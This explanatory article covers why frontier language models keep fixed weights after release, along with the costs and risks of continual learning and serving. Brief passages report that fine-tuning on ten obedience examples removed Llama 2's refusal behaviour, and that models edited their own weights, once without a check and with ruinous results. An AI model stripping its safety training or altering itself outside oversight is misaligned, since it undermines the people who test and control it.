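# Why frontier language models are frozen at deployment

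## What is fixed in a deployed model and what is not

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given some words, it computes a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of one) that might come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats, producing answers, essays and software. The most capable models at a given time are called frontier models. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build them, and most people use them over the internet, on machines that the companies run or rent. These companies train a model, save the result as a file, and run that file unchanged through millions of conversations until they replace it with another. Engineers call a model in that state frozen.

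### From training to use

The file contains weights, the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts and that determine its outputs. The network consists of simple units in layers, and each weight sets how strongly one unit affects another. The largest models may have around a trillion weights, though developers seldom publish the count. Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish.

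Training is a very long series of gradient steps. In each step the computer runs a batch of examples through the network and condenses its errors into one number, the loss. When the task is to predict the next token, the loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next. A confident right guess costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. The computer then works out, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. These slopes together form the gradient. Each weight then moves a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

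new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

If a weight is 0.500, the slope is 2 and the learning rate is 0.001, one training step changes the weight to 0.498. The same step can change all the weights, and any one of them may help store many unrelated things.

Developers train a model in two phases. In pretraining, the long first phase, the network learns to predict tokens across a very large body of mostly text data, and acquires grammar, facts and programming languages along the way. Post-training then shapes its behaviour and skills. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and further gradient steps make the preferred kind more likely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports the same order.

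Along the way the developer saves checkpoints, each a copy of all the weights at one moment. Anthropic took several while training its two models and, unless it noted otherwise, ran the published tests on the final one. (The company calls these copies "snapshots", a word that more often means a dated version that a developer promises customers to keep unchanged.)

Serving, also called inference, means running a finished checkpoint to answer requests. The computer turns the incoming text into numbers, combines them with the weights layer by layer, and produces probabilities for the next token. It computes no loss or gradient, so nothing in the process can change the weights. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot that it did a good job, which adds the praise to the conversation but does not change the weights.

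"Frozen" therefore means only that training does not change a version's weights while the developer keeps it in service. The same question can still get different answers, because the program usually draws tokens at random from the model's probabilities. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, and deploy, after which the developer may collect feedback, train a new version on it, evaluate that version, and swap it in. The new version is a different file, even if the product keeps its name.

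Developers usually continue training internally while the released version stays fixed. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, already described work on certain faults in the training of future models. According to *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning*, frontier developers retrain the base model yearly, with quick rounds of post-training in between.

### What changes around the weights

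A chatbot or a coding assistant consists of more than its weights, and developers alter the other parts often.

The part closest to the user is the context window, the text that a model can take into account at once. It holds the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user has supplied. Some windows now hold a million tokens or more, and the two million of Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro are equivalent to roughly 25 novels, according to Transformer. A model can pick up a new format or task from a few examples in its window without any change to its weights, as OpenAI showed with GPT-3 in 2020. This kind of adaptation is quick and takes little compute. On its own, though, it typically cannot match the gains from updating the weights, according to *Learning, Fast and Slow*, a paper that proposes combining the two. It is also temporary, because a new conversation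 starts with only the text that the surrounding software loads into the window.

Retrieval is one way to load the context window. The software searches a collection of documents, or the web, for relevant passages and adds them to the window. If a bank updates its refund policy in the collection in the morning, the assistant can quote the new rule that afternoon. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an operator can delete a harmful document, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights.

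Developers also write a system prompt, standing instructions that the software places before each conversation. They can change it to adjust the model's behaviour quickly. When Anthropic's tests showed that its new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors, the company largely dealt with the problem by rewriting the Claude app's system prompt, and left a more thorough fix to the training of later models.

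Safety filters and routing can turn one set of weights into two products. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. Anthropic sells Fable 5 to the general public behind classifiers, separate AI systems that inspect requests for signs of misuse. If a classifier flags a request, for example about cybersecurity or biology, the software sends it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. At launch in June 2026, Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 goes to vetted partners with some of those classifiers removed. Anthropic can tighten or relax the classifiers after launch without training the main model further.

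### A correction on Monday and another on Tuesday

Suppose a programmer uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, on a project whose team installs software packages with pnpm. The assistant uses npm instead, and she types a correction. The correction is now in the context window, so the assistant will probably follow it for the rest of the session. But in a long session the software compresses the earlier conversation to save space, and an instruction she gave only in the chat can disappear.

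On Tuesday she opens a new session. According to Anthropic's documentation, each session begins with a fresh context window, so unless something has saved Monday's correction, the assistant may well use npm again. This time she corrects it and tells it to remember. The software saves the correction in a plain text file in a folder on her computer. At the start of Wednesday's session, it loads the folder's index, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, into the context window.

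She could have got the same result on Monday. In sessions on the user's own machine, Claude Code by default saves such notes without being asked, though not every time. She could also have written the rule in the project's CLAUDE.md file, which Claude Code reads at the start of every session and which the whole team can share. Anthropic recommends adding to that file whenever a user repeats a correction from the previous session.

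Both kinds of file have limits that a change in the weights would not have. The automatic notes stay on one machine, so they are not available on her second laptop. Anthropic also warns that the model treats the files as context and may not follow them strictly, especially if they are vague or contradict each other. The weights are the same on Wednesday as they were on Monday, so her two corrections have no effect on the assistant a stranger uses to start a new project that day.

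Written notes can improve a model's performance while its weights stay fixed. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested two such models on 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank, running each task four times. Both models could search about 700 policy documents. In one condition, the model also received the correct sequence of actions after each failed attempt, then wrote itself a short rule in an external store. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 24.8% of attempts without the store and 39.7% with it. Mistral Large, an open-weight model, succeeded 2.6 times as often with the store as without it. Each model also improved when it read the other's notes, which shows that the lessons were stored outside the weights. However, the test favours the method because the models repeated tasks after receiving the solutions, so much of the gain may come from recalling answers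 rather than broader skill. All three researchers also work for the company that makes the memory system.

### What outsiders can check

The programmer can read her notes but not the weights of a closed model, and if the assistant seems worse, she has little way of finding out why.

In the spring of 2026, Claude Code's users noticed a decline in quality. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, it came from three changes to the software around the model. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. On 26 March it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning from idle sessions once, but a bug cleared it on every turn. On 16 April it added an instruction to the system prompt to keep answers short, which one later evaluation found had reduced performance by 3%. Anthropic had reversed or repaired all three changes by 20 April, and stated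 that the layer that serves the model was unaffected. Users had correctly noticed a change, but they depended on Anthropic to learn the cause. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) concluded that the models themselves were not to blame, but he was relying on the same post.

Researchers have built tests that reduce this dependence somewhat. Companies offer endpoints (addresses through which customers' software calls a model) pinned to a fixed version, but according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), customers "have no practical way to verify this consistency". When a service returns token probabilities along with the text, the paper's method can detect a change as small as one step of further training, but many services do not return them.

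Comparing the text alone is harder, because a model's answers vary from run to run and companies can legitimately run the same weights on different hardware and with different settings. *API-TAIL* (2026) allows for such variation. Its audit raised no false alarms on 26 honest endpoints, and it could detect a provider that answered a tenth of requests with another model after a few hundred queries, which cost cents. The auditor needs a copy of the genuine model to score the answers, which is possible when the weights are public. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier audit in which a third of the endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models deviated from the published weights. Outsiders have no copy of a closed frontier model, so they can only compare its current behaviour with its past behaviour, and a difference may not come from the weights.

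### Three ways to learn after deployment

Continual learning means lasting changes to a model's weights made from experience after deployment. Some writers use the term more narrowly. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* treats frequent new releases as a matter of scheduling and reserves "true" continual learning for weights that change online, as user data arrives. Much confusion arises because "a model that learns from use" can describe at least three different systems, and the programmer's correction would have a different effect in each.

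| Design | What changes | Who gets the changed weights | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared update | The model as a whole, issued as a new checkpoint | Every user | Until the next checkpoint |
| Per-customer weights | A separate set of weights, or a small add-on to a fixed model | One user or organisation | Until someone retrains or deletes it |
| Within-session update | Usually a small part of the weights, during one task | The person running that session | Normally until the session ends |

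In a shared update, the developer would collect corrections from many users, train a new checkpoint partly on them, and release it to everyone. This works well for corrections that apply to all users, such as fixing a widespread programming error, but poorly for the pnpm correction, since other teams prefer npm. The developer may also have promised not to train on the data this requires. Anthropic, for example, has committed not to train new models on the business traffic it retains for 30 days from Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

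The new training must also preserve the model's old abilities. The loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new material is called catastrophic forgetting, which McCloskey and Cohen identified in 1989. It happens because each gradient step changes the weights to reduce the loss on the new examples, regardless of what else those weights store.

Per-customer weights would give the programmer's company a version of its own. The usual tool is a LoRA adapter (the letters stand for low-rank adaptation), a small set of extra trainable weights added to a fixed base model. If the weights of one layer form a table *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the adapter adds to it the product of two thin tables, *B* with 4,096 rows and 16 columns and *A* with 16 rows and 4,096 columns:

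adapted layer = *W* + *BA*

*W* has about 16.8 million numbers, and *A* and *B* together have 131,072, less than 1% of that. Training changes only *A* and *B*, so removing the adapter restores the original model. Google already lets business customers tune its Gemini models this way. According to Transformer, adapters work for small changes but cannot add large new skills.

A within-session update changes weights while the model is in use. *Titans*, a design that Google researchers published in December 2024, puts a small memory module beside a frozen main model, and the module adjusts its own weights when it receives surprising input. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) surveys a growing group of related methods called test-time training, some of which build a small training exercise from the user's question and take gradient steps on it before answering. If the software discards these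 changes when the session ends, the released file stays the same, and the changes last no longer than a correction made in the chat. Some researchers want to add a periodic "sleep" phase that moves information from the model's context into its long-term weights, which would turn the method into full continual learning.

The reasons for freezing a model apply unequally to these designs. A malicious user who slips bad examples into a shared update affects every other user, while one who corrupts a private adapter mostly harms their own account. A shared update is cheaper to serve because everyone still uses one file, whereas private adapters and within-session updates require the machines to handle many variants at once. Safety testers can examine a shared update before release because it is a finished checkpoint. If thousands of customers had their own weights, testers would have thousands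 of versions to examine, and they could not test in advance any weights created during a session. A business that depends on stable behaviour might resist a shared update released on the developer's schedule but welcome an adapter that it controls. Forgetting is a risk in all three designs, but the damage from a session ends with that session, while a damaged shared checkpoint stays in use for everyone until the developer withdraws it.

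## Why an update is costly and may make the model worse

Developers routinely update a model without training it again from the beginning, which costs much less. Some updates do start over, but a common explanation for frozen models wrongly assumes that all of them must.

Full retraining starts from random weights and repeats all of pretraining. Developers need it when they change the size or design of the network, because the old weights no longer fit. Continued training takes further gradient steps from an existing checkpoint, which avoids the cost of repeating pretraining. Post-training already works this way. In *What's so hard about continuous learning?*, the software engineer Goedecke therefore calls the mechanics of learning after release easy, since a developer could keep running new user input through its existing pipeline.

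The newsletter Interconnects has traced several of these pipelines. GLM-5, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in February 2026, began as one base model (the product of pretraining), then went through supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers) and three rounds of reinforcement learning. For MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft ran three specialist rounds of reinforcement learning, used supervised fine-tuning to combine their results in one model, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

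OpenAI and Anthropic reveal less, so outsiders look for indirect signs. One is the tokeniser, the component that cuts text into tokens, because a new base model often comes with a new one. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, sent the same twelve short texts to several models and compared the token counts. The counts matched across GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and separately across Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. The simplest explanation is that each company kept training one base model, though a company can also pretrain a new model with an old tokeniser. This explanation is least certain for Astra, which the newsletter Latent Space described at launch as "lightly looped". That suggests a network that passes text through some of its layers more than once, and OpenAI may have trained a new base model to build it.

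### What a training run costs

The research group Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, each a single multiplication or addition. For the leading models of 2026, the best recent evidence is financial figures for a whole company.

Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, three times as much as in 2024, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. It spent another $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports from the prospectus for the company's stock-market listing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that $2.38 billion of this went to serving paying customers, and estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. That estimate includes small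 experiments and abandoned runs as well as the final training of released models, so it doesn't show what any one model cost to train.

The prospectus also describes a company with more demand than its chips can meet. When chips are scarce, a training run costs the company the revenue those chips could have earned by serving customers, on top of the electricity and hardware.

### Training on a day of traffic

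How much would it cost to learn from everything that users type? A rough calculation needs only a few assumptions.

Serving takes about two operations per token for each active parameter, because the network multiplies a number by each weight and adds the result to a sum. (Active parameters are the weights that a given token passes through. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for any one token.) Training takes about six: two for the same forward calculation, and roughly four for working back through the network to find the slopes. Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters and handles 10 trillion tokens a day. Training once on all of that traffic would take

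6 × 10¹¹ parameters × 10¹³ tokens = 6 × 10²⁴ operations a day.

At that rate, 83 days of updates would use as much compute as a full run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Serving the same tokens takes 2 × 10²⁴ operations a day, so the developer would need an additional three times its serving capacity for the updates. This ratio is the same for any model size and any amount of traffic.

A developer doesn't need to train on all of its traffic, however. Training on a 1% sample would take 6 × 10²² operations a day, or 3% of the compute used for serving. At that rate, it would take almost 23 years to use as much compute as the full training run. Reinforcement learning takes more compute per example because the model has to write new answers before it can train on them. But if the developer selected 0.1% of the traffic and had the model attempt each task 16 times, with each attempt as long as the original,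 generating the answers and training on them would take only about 6% of the serving compute.

Anthropic's $2.38 billion for serving works out to about $13 million a day. If each operation cost the same in training as in serving, training once on all of that traffic would cost about $39 million a day, and training on a 1% sample would cost about $400,000. The true cost may well be lower, since in long sessions much of the counted traffic is text the model has already processed. Serving software reuses stored results (the KV cache) for that text, and training on it again would teach the model little.

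A company with billions in revenue can afford sampled updates. Each new checkpoint must also pass safety tests, which add to the cost, but the larger difficulty is using the compute to improve the model.

### What user logs can teach

Goedecke argues that a model trained directly on its own inputs would probably get worse. He thinks many people wrongly assume that a model improves steadily with more data and compute.

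An update may make the model worse partly because logs record what users did, which is only loosely related to whether the answer was good. Someone who closes the window after one reply may have got what she needed or given up. A programmer who accepts code may find a bug in it a week later. Some areas have a reliable check, such as a test that the code must pass, but most advice and writing have none.

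There are also few examples of each useful lesson. O'Neill and Partridge (2026), in *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era*, compare a model that summarises documents with one that works as an employee. They consider continual learning essentially solved for the summariser, because a company can define good output in advance and collect thousands of examples. The model working as an employee gets tasks that nobody can list beforehand, and may be given an instruction once and have to follow it from then on. The programmer who told her assistant to use pnpm gave it that kind of instruction. A gradient step on a single short message changes the model very little, and repeating the step until the model learns the lesson may disturb other behaviour.

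### Forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting threatens a general model more than a specialised one. O'Neill and Partridge explain why with an idea from Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of the AI developer Zyphra. Parts of a network pass information to each other as patterns of numbers. If one part starts to produce a new pattern for "danger" while another still responds to the old one, the connection fails, even though each part works by itself. A general model has far more of these connections to break than a model that only processes insurance claims. They argue that the drawbacks of continual learning therefore grow with generality, and they expect specialised models to benefit first. Both work for Baseten, which sells infrastructure for running such models.

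The effect of an update also depends on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, −log *p*, which grows without limit as the probability *p* of the example answer approaches zero. An example that the model finds very unlikely therefore has a large effect on the weights, and the probability it gains has to come from other answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so an answer that the model never writes has no effect on the update.

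The difference can be expressed with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution *q* lies from another, *p*:

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*y*) log [*p*(*y*) / *q*(*y*)]

The sum runs over all possible answers *y*. In supervised fine-tuning, *p* is the training data and *q* is the model, so the sum becomes large if the model gives very low probability to an answer in the data. In reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from the original model, *p* is the model being trained and *q* is the original, so answers the model no longer gives add nothing to the sum. *RL's Razor* compared models trained by both methods to the same accuracy on a new task and found that those trained by reinforcement learning forgot less. The amount of forgetting depended on the KL divergence between the updated and original models on the new task, regardless of the training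 method.

But after some hundreds of small updates for a single company or task, a model begins to lose general abilities that it learned earlier, according to Charlie O'Neill, who runs model training at Baseten. This happens with supervised fine-tuning and with on-policy distillation, in which a model trains on its own answers under the guidance of a teacher model. Reinforcement learning changes the weights so little that general abilities survive, but for the same reason it can add only a little knowledge. O'Neill discussed the problem with Millidge and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, on a podcast that Patel (2026) published on 11 September as *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. The journalist 张 summarised their views in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?").

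The second half of that claim follows from how the method works. If the programmer's team renames an internal service, the model will almost never guess the new name, so there is almost never a correct answer to reward. O'Neill bases the first half on experience, and the summary gives no measurements. His view here is more pessimistic than in his February essay, which presented distillation as an emerging tool for continual learning.

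Training a model on new facts can disrupt its ability to use old ones that are still stored in its weights. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) invented 200,000 people with birthdays, universities and employers. They pretrained a model on 100,000 of them, taught it to answer questions about those people, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new ones. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. The researchers then briefly retrained it on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100%, so the model had not lost those facts. When they repeated the retraining and test at the end of the new training, accuracy was still 96%.

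Further training can also undo a model's safety training. Training Llama 2 on ten examples of absolute obedience, ten times each, cut its score on a test of refusing harmful requests from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten refusals brought the score back to about 99%.

These results suggest that a developer who keeps some old data and checks old abilities can undo much of the damage cheaply, but an unsupervised system may not detect it. Trying to prevent the damage without old data worked less well. When Zheng and colleagues froze the network's bottom layers during new training, accuracy on earlier tasks rose from 11% to 44%, and the other methods they tried reached at most 22%.

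Methods that protect a model from forgetting can also keep it from learning. One recent technique weakens any update that contradicts the model's confident predictions. O'Neill and Partridge object that developers want some of those updates. For example, a model that confidently named Barack Obama as the current president needed to be corrected after he left office.

### When a model stops improving

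A model can also keep its old abilities but lose its plasticity, the capacity to gain new ones. According to 张, Millidge described a basic tension between plasticity and stability, and argued that gains level off when a developer trains the same base model indefinitely, which is why developers eventually pretrain a new one. Continued training is cheap, but by this argument it only postpones full retraining. The three guests nevertheless expected releases to speed up from one every three months towards weekly, daily and even hourly.

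Choices made during pretraining affect how long a model stays plastic. One of them is weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × (slope + decay × old weight)

In the earlier example, a training step took a weight from 0.500 to 0.498. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, the step would have taken it to 0.49795 instead. This difference is tiny, but it becomes considerable over a long training run.

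In *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of several families and sizes with different decay values and then fine-tuned them. Stronger decay in pretraining consistently led to better results after fine-tuning across six reasoning tasks, five tests of language understanding and common sense, and one safety task. Values above the usual 0.1 could be better still. A low pretraining loss, which developers usually aim for, did not reliably identify the model that would learn best later.

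If this holds for frontier models, a developer who wants to update a model for years should prepare for it before pretraining begins, because the base's pretraining cannot be changed afterward. The experiments do not settle whether stronger decay would prevent the levelling off that Millidge describes, because they tested adaptation to new tasks and he was talking about endless training on one base. Han and colleagues also leave open how the benefit scales to much larger models.

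### Luck and supervision

Two training runs with the same recipe can produce models of different quality. Goedecke believes that a hundred runs on similar data, or even on the same data with different random starting numbers, would produce a hundred models with different abilities. He presents this as the common view among people who train models, but does not measure it. He also wonders whether Claude Sonnet 4 was unusually strong partly because of a lucky run.

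If he is right, a good checkpoint is worth protecting. A developer that releases new models occasionally can train several candidates and keep the best, but one that updates continuously has to either accept each new version or test it. The coding company Cursor tests each version and discards those that show no improvement.

The effects of small updates are hard to measure. Suppose a model answers 60% of test questions correctly and an update adds half a percentage point. To distinguish that gain from chance, a developer would need about 77,000 questions for each version, or fewer if both versions answered the same questions. A loss of a tenth of a point would be even harder to detect, yet 300 such losses would add up to 30 points. The developer could detect this decline by comparing each version with the original checkpoint as well as the previous one, but only in the abilities that someone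 had thought to test.

People do much of this checking today. Goedecke describes training as manual work in which someone has to back out of failed directions and rescue stuck runs. According to 张, Schulman said that post-training teams are large because people must judge how a model should behave in countless situations. Better AI systems could take over rescuing runs sooner than judging behaviour, because a stuck run is visible in the training metrics, while the right behaviour depends partly on what people want.

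### The codebase argument

Many programmers hope for an assistant that gradually learns their company's code. Goedecke thinks the industry has already tried a simpler version of this and failed. In 2023, he recalls, everyone expected companies to fine-tune models on their own repositories, but the practice largely died out because the fine-tuned models did not understand how the code worked. He doubts that an automatic process can teach a model a codebase when careful, deliberate attempts could not.

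His evidence is thin. It consists of his own impression, a discussion thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and the fact that the big AI coding companies do not sell repository-specific models as a main product. That last fact has other explanations, some of which he gives himself. Thousands of private models would be hard to make safe, and customers would be reluctant to move to a better base model if they lost what their old one had learned.

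Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested how well a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, could learn passages of text and answer questions about them without seeing them again. The Brighter Side of News' *MIT researchers teach AI models to learn from their own notes* reports that the model answered about 33% correctly with no training on the passages, and that training on the raw text barely helped. The researchers' system, SEAL, had the model write out statements that followed from each passage and then train on those. Reinforcement learning rewarded the statements that led to better answers. El Español's *Hito del MIT con una inteligencia artificial* (2025) reports that this outdid training on data generated by the larger GPT-4.1.

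Feeding a repository to a model probably does fail, as Goedecke observed, but that is stronger evidence against training on raw text than against learning from use. An assistant at work produces better training material than source files do, because it attempts a change, runs the tests and sees whether they pass. A system trained on those attempts might succeed where a fine-tune on the code alone had failed. SEAL gives Goedecke some support, however, because performance on earlier tasks dropped considerably when the researchers applied one self-written update after another. For now, written notes are still a cheaper way to teach an assistant a team's habits, and they remain usable after a change of model.

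### Editing weights without training

In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported another way to update a model in *Scalpel and Brush*. They gave GPT-6 Astra access to the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that often got stuck repeating itself. Astra found a cause in two layers and rewrote 131,072 weights, about 0.016% of the total, without any gradient steps. The small model's score on a set of 500 maths problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

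The edit made the model get stuck less often but did not teach it mathematics. The share of its answers that hit the length limit fell from 93% to 33.1%, according to the Russian article *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026). The same approach brought no significant gain in Gemma 3 270M, which rarely got stuck before the edit. Goworek and colleagues cite a critic who found that the improvement in Qwen shrank sharply under other sampling settings. The edited models are also thousands of times smaller than Astra, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*.

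Models can also write new abilities into weights, but so far mainly ones that a programmer could write as rules. When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a small network that plays the video game Breakout, the network behaved like a translated computer program. When they asked for one that recognises handwritten digits, a task that no short list of rules describes well, the network averaged 50% accuracy, while ordinary training of the same network reached 97%. *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) reports that later projects have taught Qwen models individual facts by direct editing. But *WeightBench* (2026) found that when AI editors tried to make precise repairs to large language models, they still caused severe damage elsewhere in the network.

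In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let models edit themselves. An open model with 27 billion parameters raised its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 maths problems it had not seen. Each of the sessions behind its largest gains took a few hours on a single graphics processor, a trivial amount of computing next to a training run. But the results varied from one attempt to the next. In eight sessions that began from the same weights, the model withdrew its edit in five, and two of the three edits it submitted were significant improvements. Before each decision, the researchers' software had tested the edit on problems reserved for the purpose. A smaller model in the same family, with 9 billion parameters, worked without that extra check and submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

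## Serving one set of weights to millions of users

A developer with better weights still has to run them for its users. Serving is cheap mainly because thousands of people use the same weights at the same moment, and that advantage is lost if each user has their own.

### Why sharing makes tokens cheap

To produce a token, an AI chip must read the active weights from its memory and multiply with them. For a single user, the reading takes far longer than the multiplying. Suppose a model has 100 GB of active weights and the chip's memory delivers 5 TB a second. Each token then takes 20 milliseconds, so one user gets 50 tokens a second.

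If 200 requests are waiting, the chip can read each block of weights once, apply it to all 200, and move on to the next block. Engineers call this batching. The step still takes about 20 milliseconds, but it now produces 200 tokens, or 10,000 a second. Each user still gets 50 tokens a second, and the cost per token falls by a factor of 200. On a chip that rents for $3 an hour, a million tokens would cost about $17 with one user and about 8 cents with 200.

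The saving stops when multiplying takes as long as reading. At one byte per weight, 100 GB is 100 billion weights, and each token needs about two operations per active weight. A batch of 200 therefore needs 4 × 10¹³ operations, which takes 20 milliseconds on a chip that performs 2 × 10¹⁵ a second. Beyond that point every extra request lengthens the step. *Lifecycle-Optimal Tokenization* (2026) gives a formula for this in a model's last layer, and the same reasoning applies to the others:

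time per token = (1/*B*) × max(bytes of weights ÷ memory speed, *B* × operations per token ÷ computing speed)

*B* is the number of requests in the batch. While reading the weights from memory takes longer than multiplying by them, doubling *B* halves the time per token. Once multiplying takes longer, the total time grows in proportion to *B*, so a larger batch no longer reduces the time per token.

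A provider also needs enough customers to fill its batches. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) includes this limit in its model of serving costs by requiring that the batch size divided by the seconds per token not exceed total demand for tokens per second. If a model's users together want 500 tokens a second and each receives 50, the provider has only ten requests to combine. When the paper compared its estimates with the market for two of Meta's small Llama 3 models, the fastest provider appeared to charge less than twice the rental cost of the chips. Competition had passed most of the savings on to customers, at least for those models.

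Providers now sell several combinations of speed and price. OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from November 2026, sets the "Ultrafast" rate for GPT-6.2 Astra at three times the standard rate, rising to six times in March 2027. Customers who can wait up to eight hours pay 40% less than the standard rate. Google halves the price of requests that may take a day, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. The companies do not publish their batch sizes, but these prices are what one would expect if fast answers need small batches and requests that can wait run on otherwise idle chips.

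### Reusing text the model has already read

A model uses all the earlier text each time it generates a token. For every token it reads, most layers compute two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The key helps determine how much later tokens draw on that token, and the value holds the information they take from it. Neither changes as the conversation grows, so the software stores both in the KV cache, which saves the model from processing the whole conversation again for every new token.

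The cache takes up a lot of memory. If a model stores 100 kilobytes per token, a conversation of 50,000 tokens needs 5 GB, and 200 such conversations need 1 TB. Each step may also have to read every conversation's cache, and batching cannot spread that work because conversations don't share a cache. Reading the caches of 20 such conversations would move as much data as reading the 100 GB of active weights. In long conversations, the cache can therefore limit batch size well before computation does, so developers put much effort into designs that store less per token.

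When two requests begin with the same text, such as a shared system prompt or the earlier turns of a conversation, software can reuse part of the cache. OpenAI charges $8 per million tokens for new input to GPT-6.2 Astra, $10 to store that input for 30 minutes, and $0.40 to reuse it. If a programmer's assistant sends 50 requests in half an hour, each beginning with the same 100,000 tokens, those tokens would cost her $40 without caching. With caching, the first request costs $1 and the other 49 cost 4 cents each, for a total of $2.96. Google's newest models cache shared openings of 4,096 tokens or more by default. Reused text also costs a twentieth of the normal input price on Google's platform, according to Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*.

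Any change to the weights makes these stored keys and values out of date, because they are computed by multiplying the text's representation by the weights. A change in one layer also alters what that layer passes to every layer above it. An update confined to the top layer would leave most of the cache valid, but in practice updates reach almost every part of the model. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that a single round of reinforcement learning changed at least one number in about 94% of a model's weight tables.

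After an update, a provider can discard the old cache and process the text again, or keep some machines on the old checkpoint until their conversations end. If it combined old cache entries with new weights, the answers would come from a mixture that nobody had tested. An update every few days wastes little cached work, since most cached text expires within hours anyway. One update during the programmer's session would add about a dollar to her bill. An update after every request would prevent any reuse of the cache, and she would pay the full $40 for the opening text.

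### Smaller weights and guessed tokens

Providers often serve a model with fewer bits per weight than the developer used in training, a technique called quantisation. A trillion weights take 2 TB at 16 bits each, 1 TB at 8 bits and 500 GB at 4 bits. Using fewer bits leaves more memory for caches and makes the weights faster to read, but can make the model's output worse.

The simplest form of quantisation rounds every weight to the nearest value in the coarser format, which software can do quickly for any new checkpoint. More careful methods run sample text through the model to find where rounding does the most harm, then choose the spacing between allowed values for each group of weights. Those choices suit one checkpoint, so after an update the developer may have to repeat the process and check again that the compressed model performs as well as the original. Training in low precision from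 the start avoids much of this work. Federico Cassano, who leads research on Cursor's coding model Composer 2, said in the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that his company trains with 4-bit numbers.

Speculative decoding saves time in another way. A small, fast draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one step, so it reads its weights once for several tokens. It keeps the guesses up to the first one it rejects, then supplies the next token itself. The rule for accepting guesses ensures that the output follows the same probabilities as it would without the draft model. If the draft model proposes *k* tokens and the large model accepts each with probability *a*, the average number of tokens per step is

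(1 − *a*^(*k*+1)) / (1 − *a*)

With four guesses and an acceptance rate of 80%, each step yields about 3.4 tokens. Suppose the developer updates the large model, and the old draft model matches it less well. If acceptance falls to 60%, each step yields about 2.3 tokens. The answers stay correct, but generation is about a third slower until the provider trains a new draft model. For a small update, the slowdown may be negligible.

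### Sending an update to the whole fleet

A provider runs many copies of a model at once, in data centres on several continents, and each copy needs the new weights after an update. Developers have already solved much of this problem for reinforcement learning, where one group of machines adjusts the weights while another runs the model on tasks and needs fresh weights every few minutes.

When a model is updated, most of the weights sent to the machines that run it are identical to those already there. The training machines keep a precise 32-bit copy of each weight, while the machines that run the model use a rounded copy, usually in 16 bits. Near 0.5, the common 16-bit format can represent 0.500 and roughly 0.498, but nothing in between. A training step that moves a weight from 0.500 to 0.49999 therefore changes the precise copy but not the rounded one. Hu and colleagues tracked an open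 model with 30 billion weights through five kinds of reinforcement learning. Each update changed more than 99% of the precise weights, but only 0.6% to 0.7% of the rounded ones.

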